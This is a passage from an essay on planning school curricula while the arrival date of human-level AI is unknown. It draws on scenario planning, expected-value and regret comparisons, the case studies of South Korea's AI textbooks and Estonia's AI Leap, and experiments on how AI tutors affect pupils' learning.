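A planner doesn't know the date, though, and the example mixture puts about a quarter of its probability before 2031. More importantly, if AI arrived ten years later, schools would have no more time to change the education of a child who is five now, because she would still finish school in the same year. If she entered Year 1 in September 2026, she will start her GCSE courses in September 2035. England has allowed almost four years between the review's report and the first updated courses, so a similar review would have to report by late 2031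 to change hers.

The 16-year-old will turn 18 in 2028, the year the new curriculum starts. She will leave school before any curriculum a government designs now can reach her, even though she would still have 27 working years left in 2050. If her education needs to change because of AI, most of that change has to come from colleges, universities and employers.

### If jobs change later than the technology, or sooner

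Adoption may trail capability by many years. Ord compares even a superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who has enormous potential but must start in a junior post. Running a large company takes familiarity with its culture, trusted relationships and experience of crises, some of which come only once a decade. Copies of an AI could pool what they learn, but none can have experience of events that haven't happened yet. Ord thinks the lag between superintelligence and competence in senior jobs could be anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

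If human-level AI came in 2050 and took another 20 years to reach a given occupation, the teacher of 25 would be 69 by then and probably retired. The pupil of 16 would be 60, with seven working years left, and the child of 5 would be 49, with 18 left. Even with a long lag, AI could therefore reach the occupations of today's pupils before they retire.

A 20-year lag would also give schools more warning. A government that waited until human-level AI existed, and then took 14 years to change the curriculum, would still finish before the lag ended. That would help children who started school after 2050 much more than today's pupils. But nobody can promise a 20-year lag, because the bottom of Ord's range is six months.

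But partial automation can change an occupation long before AI matches people at everything. Goodburn thinks AI already does much of the work of paralegals, who search through and draft documents, but can't easily do the work of plumbers, who use their hands in awkward spaces. A 16-year-old choosing a course needs to know what AI will do to entry-level office jobs by 2030. Knowing when human-level AI will arrive wouldn't help her much with that. Even people who are certain it will never arrive have reason to follow AI's progress at particular tasks.

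### Whether schools have to foresee it at all

Adults can learn new skills, so schools may not need to foresee every change. Goodburn argues that schools should look ahead, using the example of 1990, when teachers might have heard only rumours of the World Wide Web. But the example also supports the opposite view. Children who were five in 1990 are now 41, and most learned to use the web without help from the 1990 curriculum. A school that had tried to prepare them for it would probably have taught them software that was obsolete before they left.

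The web is an encouraging precedent only if human-level AI resembles it. People who learned to use the web could move into new jobs that computers couldn't do. A system that matches people across all cognitive abilities could learn many of those new jobs too, perhaps before a worker had finished retraining. But if retraining at 40 wouldn't help her, it's hard to see how different vocational lessons at 14 would have. The objection is therefore strongest against teaching specific job skills for the 2050s, and weaker against teaching children to read, reason and study on their own, since adults need those abilities to retrain.

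Present needs also compete for the same hours. Around a million young people in Britain are not in education, work or training, according to the Department for Education. In department data quoted by Media Drum World, 65% of secondary teachers and school leaders said that exam anxiety had led Year 11 pupils to miss school. These problems are harming pupils now, whereas the benefits of preparing for 2050 are uncertain. Suppose a lesson helps only if human-level AI arrives by 2050, which has a 65% chance under the mixture, and only if the planner has guessed correctly what will be useful then, which might be a one-in-three chance. The lesson then has about a 22% chance of helping, so when it did help it would need to be worth more than four and a half times as much as the lesson it replaced.

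If human-level AI is decades away, today's younger pupils will probably have much of their careers ahead of them when it arrives, and they will have left school before anyone can be sure of the date. That timeline doesn't establish which lessons would help them, or that those lessons should take time from reading. Ord compares the situation to that of a mayor whose town is beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't plan as if it won't erupt just because that is the likelier outcome, but he can prepare an evacuation route without emptying the town. Similarly, a school system can follow the forecasts and keep its exams easy to amend without giving up any class time.

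England's government can't put off that kind of preparation for as long as the distant date suggests. If the new curriculum lasts 14 years, like the one it replaces, the next will reach schools in 2042. The child who is five now will turn 18 in 2039, so the consultation that closes in February 2027 may be the only one on a complete new curriculum while she is at school.

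## Choosing a plan when the date is unknown

English officials have to settle their new curriculum without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord describes two mistakes policymakers make in this position. Some treat the uncertainty as permission to pick whichever credible date suits them. Because some experts expect human-level AI in 2028 and others think it is 50 years away, a minister can find one to support either announcing a technology budget or avoiding reform. Other policymakers wait for the experts to agree, which Ord doesn't expect to happen in time.

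In 2023, Hamilton and colleagues suggested a different rule, that everyone should always assume machines at least as capable as people might be only two years away. That is a good reason to stay alert, but nobody could run a school system by it. Anything that takes more than two years to bring benefits, including almost every change to an exam, would look pointless, and would still look pointless the following year.

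People who plan flood defences and water supplies face the same difficulty, and two of their methods also suit schools. In robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, planners take a proposed plan and search for futures in which it would fail, without first having to agree on a forecast. In adaptive pathways, planners lay out a sequence of actions and the conditions for switching from one to the next. A ministry can do simple versions of both on paper. It imagines several futures, picks out the steps that make sense in all of them, commits to everything else in stages, and decides beforehand what evidence would change the plan.

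### Testing a plan against several futures

A scenario is an invented picture of a possible future. The OECD's *Back to the Future of Education*, published in 2020, offers four scenarios for schooling in 2040.

| Scenario | Schools | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling extended | People spend longer in formal education, and certificates still decide careers | A smaller trained corps designs lessons, which software, robots and other staff may deliver |
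| Education outsourced | Families choose between home-schooling, tutoring, online platforms and community groups | Pay, status and contracts vary widely |
| Schools as learning hubs | Schools stay open but drop grades and uniform curricula, and work closely with their neighbourhoods | Trusted professionals work alongside outside experts |
| Learn-as-you-go | The school system has gone, and AI assistants guide people's learning throughout life | The profession has vanished |

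The OECD uses several scenarios because trends can change or end without warning. It quotes a forecast from a 1968 RAND study that by 2020 people might employ trained animals, "including ape chauffeurs".

To use the scenarios, an organisation first states its purpose and the decision it faces. It then describes life in each future and looks for signs that this future is already emerging. Next it works out where it would be strong or weak in each, then returns to today's decision. Suppose a ministry wants to buy AI tutors for every secondary school on a ten-year contract. The purchase fits "schooling extended" well. If families leave for other providers, the ministry pays for more tutors than it needs. If schools become local hubs, many will want to choose their own tools. If every child has a free assistant at home, the tutors duplicate it. Even without knowing which future is coming, the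 ministry can see that a two-year contract would avoid most of these losses.

The OECD warns against trying to judge how likely each scenario is, because people then criticise the story instead of their own strategy. It also warns against "solving" a scenario. Officials may insist that they would never let the school system collapse, but the purpose of the exercise is to plan what they would do if it already had. This advice works well when a ministry is looking for weaknesses in a plan. It's less helpful when the ministry has to spend its budget, because it can't protect pupils equally against every scenario and so needs to estimate how likely each one is.

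The OECD's scenarios are mainly about how people organise learning. Hamilton and colleagues begin with what AI might do to work, and their four futures depend on how society responds:

- Governments ban further development. The researchers think this unlikely, but people would still need an education, and schools could keep using existing AI.
- AI can do most jobs, but the law makes companies keep people in them. This "fake work" might come after 2035.
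- People connect their brains to computers to keep up with the machines, perhaps after 2045.
- Machines run the economy and everyone receives a basic income, possibly by 2040.

*What will the rise of AI really mean for schools?* (Wiliam, Hattie and Hamilton, 2023) describes the consequences for schools. Workers in ceremonial jobs would need only enough education to read out a script. People with implants might download skills and need no school. With a basic income, people could spend their time on sport, hobbies and each other, though some might struggle to find a reason to get out of bed.

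These dates are rough judgements. In this set of futures, AI stops advancing only if governments ban it, so a planner should add one in which progress stalls for technical reasons, like the slowest of the four that Hobbs and colleagues sketched for the OECD. The set is still useful for testing a plan's assumptions about the purpose of school. For example, a plan that justifies every lesson by the job it leads to has little to offer pupils in the last three futures.

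### Steps worth taking on any date

A no-regret step is an action worth taking under every plausible date for human-level AI. Teaching teachers what current AI can and can't do is a good candidate, because their pupils already use it and the training would be useful even if AI never improved again. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) reports an Estonian study from early 2024 in which 90% of upper secondary pupils had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers had never used it in their work. In a spring 2026 survey of nearly 800 teachers, 95% had started using it, but the survey was part of a national AI training programme, so it probably reached keener teachers than average.

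Making exam rules easier to amend could also help whether or not human-level AI arrives soon. If it came by 2030, officials could respond within a year or so instead of five, and if it never came, they could still correct ordinary mistakes faster. Halving the number of teacher-training places would be a bad choice while the date is unknown. It might save money if AI could soon teach whole classes, but if AI couldn't, schools would be short of experienced teachers for decades.

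The name is a little misleading, because even a good step uses time and money. A training day on AI is a day not spent on reading difficulties. To qualify, a step has to be better than the next-best use of the same resources, whenever AI matches human thinking, and few actions are. The most likely ones take little time and money and have some benefit now. Ord warns against plans that fit the details of today's world too closely, since the leading companies and their products could all be different in nine years. A lesson on how to use one company's chatbot will probably go out of date sooner than a lesson on checking its answers.

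### Committing in stages

Many worthwhile steps depend on guesses about when AI will arrive or how well it will work. A ministry can limit the harm from a wrong guess by starting small and expanding only if the results are good.

Suppose a national AI tutoring programme costs 100 points and has an even chance of working. It brings benefits worth 150 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Launching it everywhere at once has an average result of 0.5 × 150 − 100, a loss of 25. A pilot costs 10 and reliably shows whether the programme works. The ministry then launches the full programme only if it works, so the average result is 0.5 × (150 − 100) − 10, a gain of 15.

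The pilot helps only if the ministry is willing to stop after poor results. If it would go ahead regardless, the pilot just raises the loss from 25 to 35. Delay can also remove the gain. If waiting cut the benefit of a working programme from 150 to 120, the pilot would only break even. Staging therefore works best when a trial gives clear results quickly, which is easier with a homework tool than with a new subject whose value will appear in pupils' careers.

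Adaptive pathways extend this idea to a series of decisions. Each action works only up to a certain point, and planners try to keep the next one available until then. A city might raise its flood walls now and reserve land for a barrier that it may need in 2070. Similarly, a school system can avoid steps that it can't reverse. A two-year licence keeps all its later options open, but closing teacher-training colleges or selling school buildings removes some of them for a generation.

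### Three plans compared

Suppose a ministry has to choose the main direction of lessons from the age of 14. It could offer narrow training for particular jobs, broad foundations, or the same foundations with AI work added in stages. The invented scores below represent how well pupils would do overall. Job training does very well if the jobs survive and badly if they don't. The AI work helps if human-level AI comes by mid-century, but otherwise it takes time from other lessons.

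The probabilities come from the equally weighted mixture of forecasts, which was only an illustration of a method. "Early" means by the end of 2030, "mid-century" means 2031 to 2050, and "late" means after 2050 or never.

| Plan | Early (0.25) | Mid-century (0.40) | Late (0.35) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow job training | 10 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Broad foundations | 50 | 60 | 75 | 62.75 | **15** |
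| Foundations plus staged AI work | 55 | 65 | 70 | **64.25** | 20 |

A plan's expected value is its average score, with each future weighted by its probability. For the staged plan it is 0.25 × 55 + 0.40 × 65 + 0.35 × 70 = 64.25, the highest of the three plans.

A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any plan gets in that future. If AI comes late, the staged plan scores 70 and job training scores 90, so the staged plan's regret is 20. Its regret is zero in the other two columns, where it is the best plan. The foundations plan has regrets of 5, 5 and 15. A planner who wants to minimize her worst regret would therefore choose foundations, while one who goes by expected value would choose the staged plan.

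The regret rule is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, because it doesn't use them. But this means a future with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 60% chance. The result can also depend on a plan that the ministry would never adopt. In this example, Foundations won only because job training was still on the list. If the ministry rules out job training, the best late score drops from 90 to 75, and the two remaining plans tie with a largest regret of 5 each.

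The staged plan's lead in expected value is also fragile: it is only 1.5 points and would disappear if the plan's score for a late date were 65.7 instead of 70. It is more useful to ask how likely a late date would have to be to change the choice. The staged plan beats foundations by 5 points if AI comes early or by mid-century and loses by 5 if it comes late, so it leads until the probability of a late date reaches 0.50. Foundations then lead until that probability reaches 0.65, after which job training is best, assuming the probabilities of "early" and "mid-century" keep their ratio of 25 to 40.

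None of the mixtures in the earlier example crosses the first of these lines. The probability of a late date ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 under the three sets of weights, and including a sceptic raised it from 0.35 to 0.49. Someone who trusted only the LEAP experts would put it at 0.60, with most of the remaining probability on mid-century. With those probabilities, foundations and job training both score 68.5, one point above the staged plan.

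The choice could also change with time. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the updated mixture gives a late date a probability of 0.47, and the staged plan scores 67.35, only slightly above the foundations plan at 67.05. The scores would also need revising by then. The example gives a fairly firm reason to avoid narrow training unless a late date is likely, but almost no reason to spend long choosing between the other two plans. Both begin with the same foundations, so the ministry can start there and decide on each piece of AI work when it has more evidence.

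### Hedging, and how much of it suits schools

Ord recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more. He is less sure about people who already work on AI's risks, because they may be betting on an early date instead of hedging.

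A bet of that kind would neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training promising students. Ord helped found Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give to the world's poorest countries. After 17 years, more than 10,000 people had joined, and his own donations could never have matched that. He guesses that someone whose best project would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He therefore wants the community as a whole to hold a portfolio of projects, some that produce results quickly and others that take a decade.

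The reply is that early dates deserve more weight than this, because an extra person contributes more if AI arrives early, when only the few people working on the problem today will have worked on it, than if it arrives late, when many more will have joined them. Ord accepts much of this argument. He says that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

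The argument from neglect is a much stronger reason to pay for research early than to rearrange the timetable. A good classroom trial in 2027 is valuable partly because so few exist, and every other country can use the results. But an hour of AI lessons doesn't become more useful to a pupil because other schools don't offer it.

A ministry should also avoid counting the same worry twice. In the worked example, the scores for an early date already reflect how badly pupils might fare. Doubling the weight on that date as well would widen the staged plan's lead over foundations from 1.5 points to 2.2, but only by exaggerating the probability of an early date. If officials think the scores understate the harm, they should change the scores instead.

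The idea of a portfolio is harder to apply to schools. One researcher can prepare for 2028 while another prepares for 2045, but each child gets only one education. A ministry that prepared a quarter of its pupils for early AI and a third for late AI would be certain to prepare many of them for the wrong future. It can instead teach each child a mix of things suited to different dates, and test newer ideas in schools that volunteer.

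No new curriculum could reach pupils in time for human-level AI in 2028, so preparation for that date has to rely on things schools can do within months, such as training teachers and changing how they supervise coursework. Slower reforms will help only if human-level AI comes later, and a ministry should judge them on that basis.

### South Korea's textbooks and Estonia's AI Leap

South Korea and Estonia both brought AI into schools in the mid-2020s, but their governments committed to it in very different ways. South Korea put AI into its official textbooks. According to the World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025), the education ministry wanted to train all teachers to use digital technology in lessons by 2025, and set aside $760 million over three years. The plan did have stages, and after feedback the ministry held back the books for Korean and home economics and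 delayed those for social studies and science until 2027.

Even the first stage was national. The books covered English, mathematics and information studies, and were for pupils including everyone in the first year of high school. Politicians were already fighting over the books before the launch, and on 26 December 2024 the National Assembly passed a bill to make them optional materials, as The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'* reported. The launch went ahead, but only between 30 and 40 per cent of schools adopted the books in the first half of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*.

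On 4 August 2025 the Assembly voted again, passing a law that limits textbooks to printed books and e-books. This removed the legal and financial basis for using the AI versions as textbooks (The Star, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks, leaving schools, companies without funding*, 2025). Schools could still use them as optional materials (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes bill to switch AI-driven textbooks into 'education materials'*, 2025). The change took effect the next semester, for which some schools had already applied to use the AI textbooks. Publishers warned of layoffs (Choi, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, 2025).

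Supporters of the vote called it a necessary pause in a rushed project, while critics said it wasted a huge investment and damaged the country's long-term plans for AI (Yoo, 2025, *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters to more than edtech*). The textbooks had been the flagship education reform of the previous president, Yoon Suk Yeol, so the vote isn't evidence of whether pupils learned from them. The vote does show how much damage a reversal can do when a policy depends on a single legal status, because every subject and year group lost that status together when the Assembly removed it.

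President Alar Karis announced Estonia's programme, AI Leap, in February 2025. The first group was about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the organisers started with those grades because the upper secondary curriculum is flexible, which let them test and change things faster. The state and private donors each pay half the cost. About 900 pupils tried the learning app between October and December 2025, and the rest got access in late January 2026, according to Apolitical.

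The app, called ITI, asks pupils questions to help them reach an answer, but many would rather be given the answer. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, describes its first year in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*. He says that about 12,500 pupils opened accounts and between 4,000 and 5,700 used the app each month that spring. They rated it 3.07 out of 5, and their most common complaint was that it asked too many questions. Visak says these data don't show any improvement in learning. The first substantial results from a University of Tartu study of more than 9,000 pupils were due at the end of 2026.

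The organisers have also changed their minds about what to teach. They first concentrated on study skills and using AI tools, but pupils wanted to talk about their place in future jobs and whether their own creativity still had value. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* reports that the organisers now want lessons about AI to cover its effects on society, the environment and democracy.

In autumn 2026 AI Leap expanded to all upper secondary grades, vocational schools, and teachers of grades 5 to 9, though not their pupils. ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* reports that the contract with OpenAI, which helped build the app, ends in February 2027. The foundation behind AI Leap is offering up to €2 million for a supplier to take over from March 2027 until August 2028. The supplier must provide at least 30,000 accounts, so each will cost at most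 about €67 for the 18 months, including support and adapting the app to Estonian schools. If the app fails, Estonia can let the contract run out without changing a law.

The short contracts fit the organisers' outlook. One of them told e-Estonia that there was no reason to plan a technology programme more than three years ahead. That is sensible for choosing an app, but planning a school building or a teacher's career requires looking further ahead.

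AI Leap is still an imperfect example of staging. It expanded before the Tartu study had shown whether the app helps pupils learn, so the decision to expand didn't depend on the first stage's most important result. Use of the app isn't clearly growing either. In March 2026, just under half of the 7,700 pupils with accounts, perhaps 3,700, used it each week. By November the figure was about 3,200, or one in six of those with licences, although the two counts may define use differently. The foundation considers this a solid result for a trial, but that is harder to judge because no one set a target before the trial began.

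### Signposts that trigger a change

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that will trigger a change of plan. It needs a source, a threshold, a review date, someone responsible for checking it and an action that follows. "Human-level AI arrives" would be a poor choice, because people would argue about whether it had happened, and by then schools would have no time to prepare. A signpost based on a test score also needs exact test conditions. GPT-6 Astra would pass or fail an 80% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the software around it, so the ministry would have to say which software counted.

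The table lists draft signposts. Their thresholds are starting points for discussion, and each body would have to set them from its own figures.

| Who | Signpost | Review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The yearly mixture gives more than a 50% chance that human-level AI will come after 2050 or never | Every January | Add no new AI work, and put the money into foundations |
| Ministry | Two independent trials in ordinary schools find that pupils who used an AI tutor do better on a test taken without it | Every September | Pay for the next stage, or withdraw the tutor if both groups of users did worse |
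| Ministry | The OECD rates AI at level 5 for both language and social interaction | At each OECD update | Review what trainee teachers learn, before any decision on how many to train |
| District | Fewer than a quarter of licence holders use an AI tool each week after two terms | Every June | Let the licence lapse unless the supplier fixes the problem |
| District | Local vacancies for junior office staff fall by a fifth two years running | Every November | Offer fewer places on courses that lead only to those jobs |
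| School | A class's average mark for supervised work is 15 points lower than for similar homework | End of each term | Set that kind of task in class |
| School | Fewer than half the teachers can show a colleague a mistake that AI makes in their subject | Every spring | Spend the next training day on it |

The first ministry signpost comes from the worked example, in which foundations overtake the staged plan when the probability of a late date reaches 0.50. AI Leap's app would have triggered the first district signpost, since one in six is less than a quarter. That might have been unfair to an app still in its trial phase, but the foundation would at least have had to explain why it was continuing.

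Signposts also give false alarms. Suppose one has a 20% chance each year of triggering a needless change. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the ministry acts only when the signpost triggers two years in a row, and each year's error is independent, the chance falls to about 13%. Waiting for the second year also delays the response to a real alarm by a year.

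The harder a decision is to undo, the more evidence schools and ministries should wait for. A school can move a task from homework into class based on one term's marks and move it back after the next. A ministry considering training fewer teachers should wait for several years of evidence from ordinary classrooms, because it can't quickly fix a teacher shortage if it is wrong.

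## Deciding what to teach

The ministry in the worked example could put off choosing between its two best plans because both begin with broad foundations, but someone still has to decide what those foundations contain. Pupils have a fixed number of lessons, so adding a new topic means dropping an existing one.

The OECD's *What should teachers teach and students learn in a future of powerful AI?* suggests asking three questions about curriculum content. Which knowledge and skills might AI soon attain? Which of those will stay important for people anyway, and why? And what will people need to learn that they don't learn now?

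Schools can have practical, cognitive or intrinsic reasons to keep teaching a skill that AI can now do. A practical reason is that people will use the skill, perhaps to check a machine's work. A cognitive reason is that learning it helps them think or learn other things. An intrinsic reason is that the skill is worth having for its own sake, which is why people still learn the piano when they could play a recording.

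The practical reason for teaching long division is weak, since almost everyone carries a calculator, and few people enjoy it enough to justify teaching it for its own sake. The case for it therefore depends on the cognitive reason, that it helps pupils understand numbers and, later, algebra, which researchers can test. Practical reasons for teaching a skill tend to weaken as AI improves, while intrinsic reasons don't depend on AI. AI's effect on cognitive reasons is harder to judge, because a skill that only leads to other skills is worth no more than they are.

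### A trial run in science

In September 2024 the OECD and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (NASEM) applied these questions to school science. They invited seven American experts in science education to a day-and-a-half workshop in Washington. The organisers asked them to imagine that AI would surpass human experts at all scientific reasoning and problem solving soon enough to affect the job prospects of most pupils now at school. In this scenario, AI would still be worse than people at physical tasks and many social ones. Full employment would remain possible, but people couldn't compete with AI at the scientific reasoning in their jobs.

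Ten short stories illustrate this future. In one, an AI assistant manages a young woman's diabetes and works out that she is allergic to sesame. Her nurse treats wounds and runs a support group, and he rarely needs advanced science. The assistant could help with her anxiety too, but she also likes to meet people with the same problem.

The experts quickly agreed that school science should produce "competent outsiders", people who don't specialise in every science but can understand scientific information, use it and judge whether to believe it. They wanted pupils to learn how science arrives at its claims, take part in public decisions, find meaning and joy in science, and use AI critically. Many school systems already have goals like these, but the experts expected AI to change the emphasis among them, with less weight on preparing a minority for scientific careers.

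Even a change of emphasis would alter lessons a good deal. A unit on sound often starts with the idea of a wave, and pupils watch sugar jump on plastic film when someone hits a drum nearby. The experts preferred to start with a problem such as traffic noise, so that pupils ask how the sound reaches their bedrooms and what would block it. The experts would also cover less of each science in detail and spend more time on probability and on how a change in one quantity affects another.

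Seven people from one country can't settle what schools should teach, and these seven had wanted many of the same changes before AI was a consideration. Employers or university physicists might have used the scenario to defend something different. Some of the group also doubted that AI could ever produce an original theory, and they rewrote the scenario's assumptions so that AI would do many scientific and technical tasks instead of outperforming experts at all scientific reasoning. Their conclusion that the goals would hardly change applies to that milder scenario. AI's results in mathematics since then have made the original version easier to take seriously.

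### The search for future-proof skills

A more common approach is to predict which skills employers will want and teach those. The economist Daniel Susskind (2026), in the lecture *Education and Its Limits*, argues that nobody can do this reliably. His main example is England, which in 2014 began requiring state schools to teach coding from age five, in place of lessons on word processing and spreadsheets. Michael Gove, the education secretary behind the change, wanted to give every child the computing skills to succeed in the 21st century. Many other countries then made similar changes.

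ChatGPT then proved particularly good at writing code. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had written 90% of its own code. Susskind concludes that the English reform barely prepared children for the next five years, let alone the century.

This is too harsh. A child who started school at five in 2014 is only 17 now, and Susskind offers no figures on how pupils who took the lessons have fared at work. The word-processing lessons would hardly have served them better. Coding also makes pupils break a problem into exact steps and find out why a program fails, which could help them direct an AI that writes the code. But that is a cognitive benefit, and ministers promoted the reform on practical grounds. If they had wanted to improve pupils' thinking, they should have compared coding with other ways to do that, such as more mathematics.

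Manpower forecasting applies the same idea to a whole workforce. Officials estimate an industry's future output, the output per worker and the qualifications workers will need, and then set the number of training places. Suppose they expect demand for a service to grow by 50% over 15 years and each worker's output to grow by 20%. They will need 1.25 times as many workers (1.5 ÷ 1.2). If AI doubles each worker's output instead, they will need only 0.75 times as many. But if AI also lowers prices and demand rises to three times today's level, they will need 1.5 times as many. Officials could therefore have reason to cut training places by a quarter or raise them by half, depending on how much demand grows.

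Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists overestimated how soon AI would replace them. Joe Biden made the opposite mistake in 2019, when he told a rally that anyone who could throw coal into a furnace could learn to program. He was recommending programming as protection against automation, but it was a skill AI would soon acquire.

Some forecasts in education planning are more dependable than others. A ministry can estimate how many primary teachers it will need in four years because the children have already been born, and it needs that estimate to plan teacher training. But the estimate covers only a few years and depends mostly on the number of children, whereas someone choosing job skills for a five-year-old has to predict both technology and the demand for those skills decades ahead.

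### Job training and a broad education over a working life

If nobody can predict which jobs will last, a broad education might protect people better than training for one occupation. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) tested this with data from 11 countries in the 1990s International Adult Literacy Survey.

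A simple comparison of employment rates would be misleading, because people who choose vocational courses differ in other ways from those who don't. The researchers instead looked at how the gap between the two groups changes with age, a method called difference-in-differences. These invented figures show how it works:

| | Employed at 25 | Employed at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational education | 85% | 65% |
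| General education | 80% | 72% |
| Gap | +5 points | −7 points |

The gap moves 12 points against the vocational group. If that group had poorer parents, for example, and this lowered its employment equally at every age, subtracting one gap from the other would cancel out the effect.

Hanushek and colleagues found strong support for such a trade-off. Vocational education helped people into work when they were young but left them less adaptable and less likely to have a job later in life. The pattern was especially clear in countries that rely on apprenticeships. An earlier version of the paper, by Hanushek, Woessmann and Zhang (2011), found the trade-off in 18 countries, and the result held when they allowed for differences in ability and matched people with similar characteristics.

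An important weakness of the comparison is that the 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds in a single survey are different people who went to school 30 years apart. If vocational courses became broader in that time, the younger group might do better at 55 than the older group did. People in physical jobs may also stop work early because of poor health rather than outdated skills. And the comparison measures employment, not lifetime income, so people who start earning sooner may still earn more overall.

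AI could also break the old pattern, in which a broad education helped people move into office work. By the OECD's exposure measure, AI is now closest to meeting a job's requirements in office work, so a plumber with no academic qualifications might keep working longer than an administrator with several. The study is therefore a better argument against narrow courses than against practical ones. An apprentice electrician who also studies mathematics and writing, for example, learns a trade and has some chance of learning another later.

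The value of adaptability also depends on when human-level AI arrives. Adaptability helps most while AI can do some jobs and not others. That period could last for most of a pupil's career if human-level AI arrives late, but it would be shorter if it arrives early.

### What happens to skill when AI does the practice

Pupils may not learn the basics if schools respond to this uncertainty by letting them use AI for everything and teaching them whatever they still need later. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested this in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

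Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each one, teachers revised a topic with the class, then pupils practised on their own and sat a closed-book exam with very similar questions. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The first group had only their notes and textbook. The second also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a tutoring version, which had access to the correct solutions and the mistakes pupils often make, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

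The table shows each group's estimated score out of 100, after adjusting for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

| Practice with | Score in practice | Score in the exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127%, and its hints prevented the harm to exam scores. But its users' exam scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of pupils who had only their books.

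The researchers think pupils who used the plain chatbot did poorly on the exam mainly because they treated it as a crutch and skipped the thinking. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot got the answer right only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the poor results. If they did, pupils should have done worst on exam questions that matched the problems it most often got wrong, and the researchers found little sign of this for errors of logic, by far the most common kind. A more accurate chatbot could tempt pupils to rely on it even more.

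Pupils who used the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Schools should therefore be careful about relying on pupils' ratings of AI tools. Estonian pupils complained that their learning app asked too many questions, but the questions may be what makes them think.

The Turkish experiment covered only one school, and each exam came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show how much pupils remembered months later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) got a very different result with 210 American undergraduates. The students had 35 minutes to learn about a subject such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the groups could use ordinary ChatGPT, with no safeguards or training. Access to ChatGPT raised the share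 of correct answers on a test without AI by 6.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 56.3%. The advantage was still there a week later.

The undergraduates used AI differently from the Turkish pupils. Of those allowed to use it, 44% had it explain difficult ideas and only 16% had it draft answers. Students with access spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up than those without it. They had to learn facts and ideas, and the AI saved them effort on drafting. The Turkish pupils had to learn to solve problems, which the chatbot did for them. Rule-breaking may also explain part of the American result, because students who had been free to use AI broke the rules more often during the test.

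Other trials fit this distinction fairly well. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* describes Chinese university students who revised an English essay in one of four ways. Those who used a chatbot produced the best essays but learned no more about the topic than the rest. In an American experiment, 12% of the students who wrote an essay with ChatGPT could quote a line from it within the hour, compared with 89% of those who wrote without it. Students who wrote alone before using the chatbot remembered more.

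Careful teaching can change the result. In a trial at Harvard, students learned more physics in less time from an AI tutor than in a class that used the same teaching principles. Pupils in nine Nigerian secondary schools made medium-sized gains when they worked in pairs with an ordinary chatbot after school and teachers showed them how to use it. Some of those gains may have come from the teachers or the extra sessions. The OECD warns that the evidence is limited and that many of the studies are small.

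These trials show how pupils can lose or gain the ability to work unaided, but they don't show that people will need it. The usual practical reason for teaching it is that somebody has to check what AI produces. Susskind cites a collection of nearly 1,500 legal decisions involving material that AI had made up, which lawyers who knew the law would have been better able to spot.

The need to check AI's answers may not remain a good reason to teach a skill. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers and gets ten wrong. A person checks them all and fixes the ten errors, but also wrongly changes 1% of the correct answers, which adds about 100 new errors. Once AI is that reliable, checking every answer does more harm than good, and schools will need cognitive or intrinsic reasons for teaching the skill.

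### How to divide the timetable

Susskind wants schools to go back to literacy, numeracy and critical thinking. He argues that every advanced skill depends on these, so they are worth teaching whatever the future brings. He also notes that 15-year-olds' scores in the OECD's international tests have been falling since about 2009, well before ChatGPT. His argument works as long as people still need some advanced skills. If AI took over all of them, people would still need basic skills for other things, such as reading a contract or following an election.

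He would also spend about a third of all time in education, from primary school onwards, on using AI effectively and critically. In a 25-hour school week, that is more than eight hours. He would teach this within every subject rather than as a separate one, and told CNN that all subjects, including history and art, should have time with AI and protected time without it. His model is a proposal made around 1980 by the British academic Wilfred Cockcroft that pupils should learn mathematics with and without a calculator, and that exams should test both.

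Susskind's own objection to future-proof skills applies to the third he gives to AI. He replies that the one safe prediction is that the future will be full of more capable technology, but more capable technology can be easier to use. If an AI understands an ordinary request, nobody needs lessons in how to phrase it. Susskind also gives no evidence for choosing a third rather than a tenth.

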